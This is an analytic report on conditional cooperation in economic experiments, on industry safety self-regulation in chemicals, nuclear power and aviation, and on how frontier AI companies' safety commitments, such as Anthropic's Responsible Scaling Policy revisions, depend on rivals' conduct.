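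## Do people in experiments behave as conditional cooperators?

Many people in experiments cooperate more when others do, though usually a little less than the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr devised the standard way to measure this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). They divided 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or give it to a group project, which paid all four members 0.4 tokens per token given. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens, but if all four gave everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20.

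Each student chose an amount to give and filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three group members. In each group, a die then selected one student whose table would count, so any entry could cost real money. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity. A student who cared only about money would have written zero in every row.

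| Pattern | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator: gives more as others give more | 22 | 50% |
| Free-rider: gives nothing whatever others give | 13 | 30% |
| Hump-shaped: matches others up to about 10 tokens, then gives less | 6 | 14% |
| Other | 3 | 7% |

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and unconditional cooperation was very rare. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their results as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free-riders. However, some conditional cooperators are more committed than others. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, identified a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators, who made up only about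 a quarter of their participants.

### Why cooperation decays

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich matched the others' average exactly, and only 12% of the entries in this group's tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this tendency to give less than the others, together with the free-riders, explains why giving declines in almost all experiments that repeat the game.

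Suppose four players each give 10 tokens in the first round. In each later round, each gives 90% of the other three's average from the round before. After five more rounds, each gives 5.9 tokens. If one of the four is a free-rider who never gives anything, the other three each give 0.8 by then. Even if those three matched the average exactly, they would each give 1.3, because the free-rider lowers the average they each see.

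An unconditional contributor has the opposite effect. If one player always gives 20 tokens, three players who match at 90% settle at 15 each. If a free-rider replaces one of those three, the remaining two settle at about 8.6 each. A firm that profits from safety whatever its rivals do could support conditional cooperators in the same way. Unconditional contributors are rare in the laboratory, where nobody has a private reason to give.

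*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of 134 Honduran villages, found that giving declined much more slowly. Over ten rounds, the average contribution fell from just over 7 of a possible 12 lempiras to about 6. After the third round, contributions clustered at a low level and a high one. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, but the number who gave everything stayed between about 218 and 237. These persistent contributors may be one reason giving didn't collapse.

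Some people also keep cooperating when they know the game is about to end. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people each played 400 ten-round games. Most learned to defect before the last round, and did so earlier as they gained experience, as backward reasoning predicts. But a significant minority consistently cooperated as long as their partners did.

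Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) find in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* that hump-shaped players can help to keep cooperation going, even though they cut back when others give a lot. The paper puts the share of such players at about 10% across samples. In its simulations, successful strategies spread, and in some cases a group gets most of its benefit in a jump once about half of the possible contributions have come in. In those cases, hump-shaped players make up about 56% of the population in groups of 12, and unconditional contributors 23%. Without the hump-shaped strategy, players who never contribute take over once groups have nine or more members.

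This works because one unconditional contributor is enough to lift a group of hump-shaped players over the jump, so contributing pays. Protection may therefore remain stable even if a firm eases off once enough rivals invest in safety, provided that partial investment is enough. Easing off would be disastrous in an industry where one careless firm can undo everyone's precautions.

### When the lowest choice counts

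*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments on groups whose results depended on their least careful member. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A player who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did, while a player who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone chose 1.

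Nobody in this game can gain by undercutting the others, yet in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. When the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of several similar experiments. The last column below adds how likely a player would have to think each other player was to choose 7 in order to prefer 7 to 1, assuming the original payoffs and that the others chose independently between those two numbers.

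| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | About 95% |

Weber found that a large group can succeed if it starts small. Five groups that began with 12 members all ended with a lowest choice of 1. In other sessions, two people played first and the rest joined at times announced in advance, until all 12 were playing. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1 at full size, some at 7, but only when newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds.

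For firms, this favours an agreement that starts with two leading developers and adds others who have watched it work. But Weber decided when each person could join and start affecting the results, whereas a company close to the frontier can endanger an agreement before the members are ready to admit that company.

### A danger at an uncertain point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied groups that had to contribute enough in total to avoid a disaster. Groups usually succeeded when they knew the required total, and uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the required total was uncertain.

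For example, suppose ten firms would each lose 30 in a disaster, which they can prevent by spending 100 between them. If nine firms have spent 10 each, the tenth gains by paying 10 to avoid a loss of 30. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Each unit of spending then reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the firm that pays for it and 3 to all ten together. This uncertainty turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average requirement is still 100.

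If the range were narrower than 30, each unit within it would be worth more than 1 to the firm that spent it, and full prevention would again be an equilibrium. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a later experiment, published in 2014. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small but almost never when it was large. Research that locates a danger more precisely could therefore help firms cooperate even if it doesn't make the danger look greater.

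### Does the belief threshold predict cooperation?

The belief threshold of a repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts experienced players' behavior well, especially when the threshold is low. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. The experiments varied the payoffs and the chance of another round, and participants played a series of games with different partners. The table shows the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a game.

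| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant (threshold below one half) | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. A threshold just below one half wasn't enough for widespread cooperation either. Two experiments had a 7/8 chance of another round. In one, the payoffs imply a threshold of 5%, and 86% of people cooperated in the opening round of the seventh game. In the other, cooperating alone was much more costly, so the threshold was 35%, and only about a third cooperated.

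Among games with thresholds below one half, cooperation by the fifteenth game was about 11 percentage points lower when the threshold was ten points higher. Above one half, the threshold had no clear effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette couldn't tell whether the threshold predicts cooperation better than the margin by which the chance of another round exceeds the risk-dominance cutoff, because the two measures move together in the available data.

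People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their last partner had opened by cooperating, although the new partner was usually someone else. We would expect this from players who revise their estimate of how many others will cooperate and compare it with a threshold.

Three simple rules (always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) made up most of the strategies in 15 of 17 experimental conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject Breitmoser's view that most experienced players choose at random after a disagreement. In their data, five fixed rules account for 84% of play after the fourth game, excluding games that lasted only one round.

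People respond much more strongly to the prospect of future rounds once they have had practice. For one set of payoffs, the estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested these ideas in an AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company and raced once against another participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also earned them more right away. Each then saw the other's choice, earnings, risk and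 position. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. Only a winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

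If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the maximum risk determines which game they are playing. Mutual safety earns each player 59 points, and mutual unsafe development earns each player 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If only one player is unsafe, that player expects 121.6 points multiplied by the same chance, and the safe player expects 5.4. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium when the maximum risk reaches 0.515, and mutual unsafe development stops being an equilibrium above 0.921.

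Between these risk cutoffs, the players are in an assurance game. The payoffs imply the following belief thresholds, which the paper doesn't calculate. The last column gives the average share of unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Game over the whole race | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deadlock | None, since unsafe development always pays | 64% |
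| 60% | Assurance game | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | Assurance game | 0.03 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, players should have been willing to develop safely even if they thought their rival was only 3% likely to do the same. Yet participants chose unsafe development as often as they did when the maximum risk was 60%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a participant's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% group, which made significantly more unsafe choices than the other two groups.

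The threshold may have had so little effect because participants lacked practice, since each person raced only once. Participants could also use more complicated strategies. A player facing a rival who always develops safely can develop unsafely once, take a lead of half a step, and then win with almost no risk. So when Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last choice, always developing safely is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, and the cutoffs of 0.515 and 0.921 no longer apply.

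The equilibria of this larger game match the evolutionary results described earlier, so theory still predicts much safer behavior at 90% than at 60%. The evolutionary model fits the data best when payoffs barely affect which strategies spread, which suggests that participants didn't respond closely to the incentives.

Participants seemed to respond to each other. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607) when the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. This estimate applies to participants who had just chosen safely themselves and whose position in the race was average.

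The effect is less certain than this figure suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a type of analysis that gives each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe choices. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.282, which makes the odds only 1.3 times as high, and the result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the association may also run in the other direction. A persistently unsafe participant may provoke unsafe replies, and that participant's next unsafe choice then looks like a response to those replies.

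The effect of falling behind is narrower than the paper's title implies. When both companies had just chosen safely, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

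### From participants to firms

The share of conditional cooperators in a public goods experiment isn't an estimate of their share among firms. Students in Zurich gave up money because of how they felt about other people's contributions. A company's managers may have similar feelings, but they also answer to investors and depend on staff and customers. Even among individuals, the share changes with the payoffs. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found more conditional cooperation when people had less to gain by defecting and when defection would do more harm to a partner who had already cooperated. They conclude that conditional cooperation isn't a fixed trait.

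The effects of group size and of an uncertain danger point are more likely to carry over to companies. They don't depend on generosity, and a company's managers would face the same doubt about whether every rival will be careful. Unlike most of these participants, companies can talk, sign contracts and hire inspectors. Weber notes, however, that large groups in the laboratory find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

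The strong results on the belief threshold come from people who had played many short games with clear payoffs and accurate information about what their partners had done. Companies have expert advice and experience of competition, but a race to build a decisive technology may happen only once, and rivals may learn what each other did months late. Companies may therefore behave more like beginners, who respond weakly to the length of the game. Simulated races might help managers practise, though none of these experiments tested that.

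The AI race experiment also differs from real races in who bears the risk. Its loser was safe from a setback, so staying behind was a form of protection. A company that loses a real race could still suffer from a disaster caused by the winner. Matching a rival's unsafe conduct may then be less attractive if it adds to the danger, or more attractive if it only keeps the company from falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the risk private to isolate each participant's own incentives, so their results don't establish how people would race under a shared threat.

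## What happened in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation?

In chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, an accident at one firm can hurt its rivals too, so each firm has reason to care how much the others spend on safety. After disasters in the 1970s and 1980s, all three industries faced pressure to raise the standards of their most careless firms. US nuclear operators built the strongest system, in which chief executives saw each other's inspection grades and a regulator could close a plant.

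### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how far investors blamed the whole US chemical industry for one firm's mistakes. They tracked the share prices of other chemical firms for five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%. Over the whole period, the firm responsible for an accident lost about 1.4% on average.

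The industry responded with Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made a condition of membership in 1989. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets, so a firm could meet the demand for less waste by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress. The association said it would expel persistent offenders but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

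In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than non-members. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the gap was not significant in the models that allowed for fixed differences between firms.

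Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because membership shielded them from criticism. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to firms that hadn't joined.

Their models that account for fixed differences between firms rely on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from firms' reasons for joining. They predicted each firm's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, which should have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Their early results showed no average reduction in pollution relative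 to plant size, and their published estimate is that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

Responsible Care looks better on accidents than on pollution. Among 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership prevented an estimated three or so accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.7 by another. These results are compatible with those on pollution, because an accident damages the firm's own plant and share price, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. The programme may have spread precautions that already paid for themselves but not persuaded firms to spend money on protecting others.

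Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry set up its Responsible Care program, investors barely marked down other firms after an average accident at one of them, and that non-members gained as much protection as members. They attribute this to better communication, including thousands of plant tours and a quick joint response to accidents. But a firm that no longer suffers from its rivals' accidents has less reason to press them to operate safely.

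The association, now the American Chemistry Council, later decided that outsiders should certify its members, and made this compulsory from 2005. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

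Certifiers may have had little left to enforce that the law didn't already require. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so these more recent figures can't settle the matter.

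### Nuclear power: grades in a private room

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 turned the public against nuclear power in general. That December, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose first chairman described each operator as a hostage of every other. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites and funded INPO's $99 million budget according to how many reactors each owned.

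Every two years, a team of about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each site. A third of them worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. Rivals therefore saw each other's plants from the inside. The industry still lends staff to INPO, which had about 60 people on loan alongside its own staff of 300 in January 2026, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

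INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never saw the grades, but the utilities' mutual insurer did and charged well-rated plants lower premiums. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and none ever left. INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down.

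This pressure could be slow to work, as it was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and co-owned with other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened in a letter that Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO warned the company of declining performance after an inspection in December 1984, and a year later gave the plant its lowest grade. The plant kept running for another 15 months, until the NRC ordered it to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. General Electric engineers working there under contract made the reports after complaining to managers without success. The company's investigators were later told that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

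The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown, but in Pate's chronology the engineers played a more direct part. INPO had more influence afterwards. In January 1988 Pate asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. TMIA, a campaign group, records that Austin resigned about three weeks later and that the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. NRC (1988) described the fine that followed as the largest ever for a utility. The company had therefore ignored its peers for more than two years before it incurred these large losses.

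NRC figures show that between 1985 and 2007 unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold and workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to these improvements, because every US operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own supervision after Three Mile Island, though critics doubted how well it enforced its decisions. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had yet to carry out.

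Some of the improvement would have paid for itself anyway. An idle reactor earns nothing, so a utility gains from avoiding unplanned shutdowns whatever its rivals do. Regulation also limited competition for customers. In the terms of the airline model, a careless rival therefore took little or no profit from a careful firm, which made safety cheaper to maintain than it would be in an open market.

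### Aviation: bags from another airline

The danger that the interdependent security model describes was known before Lockerbie. In June 1985 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Air India flight 182 off Ireland and killed 329 people. The suitcase had travelled from Vancouver on another airline, and the passenger who checked it in never boarded.

Three and a half years later, a bomb in a transferred suitcase killed 270 people on Pan Am flight 103 and in Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal write that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected the bag. But the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism reported in 1990 that Pan Am's practice at Frankfurt was to X-ray bags arriving from other airlines, without checking that each belonged to a passenger on board. X-ray machines of the time were poor at finding plastic explosive. The commission also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration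 (FAA) for failing to enforce its own rules.

Pan Am could not see how carefully another airline had checked a bag before handing it over. It could have protected itself by searching every unaccompanied transferred bag, but that would have cost money and delayed flights. El Al, the Israeli airline, had long paid for much stricter checks of its own because it was a frequent target. An airline therefore depends on its rivals' checks of transferred bags only if it finds checking them again too expensive.

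In 1992 a jury found Pan Am guilty of wilful misconduct, which removed a treaty limit on the damages its insurers had to pay. The airline had gone out of business seven months earlier, so the verdict could no longer change its conduct.

Universal screening of checked bags began in the United States only after the government required it. Airlines didn't screen most checked bags on domestic flights in the 1990s, although a White House commission recommended matching bags to passengers in 1997. By September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission, a computer system selected certain passengers, and airlines held their bags until those passengers had boarded. Two months after the attacks, Congress ordered the screening of every checked bag and gave the work to a new federal agency, so no airline had to worry about being the only one to pay for it.

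### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under competition from Airbus. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing set aside the idea of an entirely new aircraft and updated the 737 instead. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

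In both 737 MAX crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. In 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee found that pressure to keep up with Airbus had led Boeing to put cost and schedule ahead of safety. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the software as a minor change. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

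The Deepwater Horizon commission praised the use of manufacturers' engineers to do some of the FAA's work as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. It also noted that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. Boeing had wanted safer flying because it needed more people to fly. Under a similar arrangement, Boeing later skimped on safety when it risked losing customers to Airbus.

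Boeing was under pressure because Airbus had a better product ready sooner. Proof that Airbus was spending generously on safety would not have relieved that pressure, and nothing in the House investigation suggests that Boeing skimped on safety because it thought Airbus was doing the same. The case is therefore evidence that competition can weaken safety, but it provides little evidence about conditional cooperation.

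US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. A second sensor and proper training would have cost far less. Even when an accident would cost a firm a great deal, the firm may not protect the public if its managers underestimate the chance of one.

### What separated the cases

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Baggage | Airliners |
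|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in the programme | 26 utilities | Many airlines | Two main manufacturers |
| **What rivals could see** | Reported emissions, but not effort | Every site's grade | Little about a bag's earlier screening | The finished plane, but not its safety analysis |
| **Penalty for skimping** | Expulsion, which nobody suffered | Peer pressure, premiums, closure | Fines and lawsuits | Grounding and prosecution |
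| **Effect of a rival's accident** | Lower share price | Threat to the whole industry | Possible loss of the firm's own plane | Possible gain in sales |

The nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry in every row of the table, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but two pieces of evidence suggest it was penalties. Outside certification made chemical firms' conduct easier to check, with no measurable benefit. At Peach Bottom, INPO already knew how bad the plant was, but Philadelphia Electric made lasting changes only after the regulator shut it down. The evaluators embedded in AI companies have access similar to that of INPO's inspectors, but the companies face no comparable penalties for what the evaluators find.

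It probably also helped that nuclear power had few firms. INPO's president could put all 26 chief executives in one room, which nobody could do with 1,500 chemical firms. But Boeing had only one large rival and still skimped on safety.

Shared reputation is a better explanation of why firms founded these bodies than of why they obeyed them. If a rival's accident simply takes 1% off a firm's value, the firm would like its rival to be more careful, but its own precautions are worth the same as before. It has reason to pay for inspectors and support penalties, but it may still skimp on safety if it can escape the penalties itself. A rival's conduct changes the value of the firm's own precautions only if it can make them useless, as when a bag transferred from another airline contains a bomb, or if the public will give a careful firm no credit while others are careless.

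These are only a few cases, and the government regulated safety in all of them, so none shows what firms would do on their own. Each industry also had a disaster that most of its firms survived and could learn from. Boeing was under pressure to catch up, but no firm in these industries was racing for a lead that would let it shut out its rivals permanently. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs could reopen it and still have its customers. An AI company has much more to lose by stopping if it expects nearly everything to go to whichever firm finishes first.

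## What have AI companies promised and done when rivals might not follow?

AI companies have made many of their most demanding safety promises conditional on what rivals do. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed some work without waiting for anyone else. The delays were short and mostly concerned the security of the companies' own systems.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to match

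In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. If Anthropic reached a level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development and release. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 others that have since adopted similar ones.

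The promise always had an exception for rivals' conduct, which Anthropic put in a footnote. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

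On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and publish regular reports on the risks its models pose. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but won't commit to providing it on its own.

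This kind of security can become cheaper as more rivals take part. Under the recommendations, a developer must defend its models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime don't have to treat each other as possible thieves, so when a powerful rival joins, the others may need to spend less.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report another reason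 the company gave. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it an incentive not to admit crossing one.

If Anthropic could see exactly what its rivals were doing, its 2024 and 2026 policies might lead to much the same conduct, with strong safeguards when rivals had them and weaker ones when they didn't. When it can't see, doubt about rivals favours carrying on under the 2026 policy, whereas it favoured caution under the 2024 one. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it only if rivals fell short, but it now starts from a lower level and will raise it only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

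### Which rival conduct triggers which duty?

Anthropic lists its duties towards competitors in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The strongest duties apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is close to the second test, so these duties could apply soon.

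| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
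| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |
| None of the above | No duty to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay if it is level with a careless rival, or if it can't tell whether the rival is careless. The company admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If two companies adopted these rules and neither had a clear lead, each could wait for proof of the other's precautions before delaying.

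The duty to match careful competitors also has the highest possible participation threshold, because one careless competitor at the frontier cancels it. Such a threshold makes more sense when a single firm could endanger everyone than when each careless firm adds only a little to the danger.

Anthropic has promised to delay only while it has a wide lead over its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, a narrow lead favoured restraint when the risk was moderate.

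Matching a better safeguard is a much smaller commitment, because Anthropic has to do it only when the cost is no higher than its competitor's. Williams and Freund still welcome the commitment and hope other companies will copy it. It should at least help good methods spread once somebody has paid to develop them.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other developers are creating similar dangers anyway, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

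Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition matters most because it prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a careless rival's level.

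Google DeepMind's position was less definite. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. It didn't specify how many organisations would be enough. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, when it separated its company plans from its industry recommendations, but gave more detail about what would trigger a delay.

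### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, its three options were to pause and fall behind, to invoke its exception and look for reasons to call the added danger small, or to drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't honour, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

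They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Admitting a high risk in a published report and then going ahead probably won't cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They say that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made more promises on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

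In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change mainly as a matter of trust, because Anthropic went back on commitments that people had relied on. Many had believed the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct them. This history will make it harder for the company to persuade rivals to rely on its next promise. But a rival that had read the footnote closely would have had little reason to rely on the old promise.

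### Restraint and talk in 2026

In the table below, an act is unilateral if a company gave something up whatever its rivals did, conditional if the company would act only if others did too, and talk if nobody gave anything up.

| Date | Act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Unilateral |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for AI developers to slow down or pause together | Conditional |
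| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some training after security incidents | Unilateral |
| July | Employees of AI companies ask the US government to prepare tools for pacing | Talk |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to pace the frontier | Talk, apart from a unilateral promise to admit evaluators |
| September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis support him | Talk, apart from OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators too |
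| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay, a 14-day rule and a hold on new general releases | Unilateral |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Talk |

The delay to Mythos may have been the act of restraint that involved the greatest sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the delay and Amodei's other examples of restraint involved real sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

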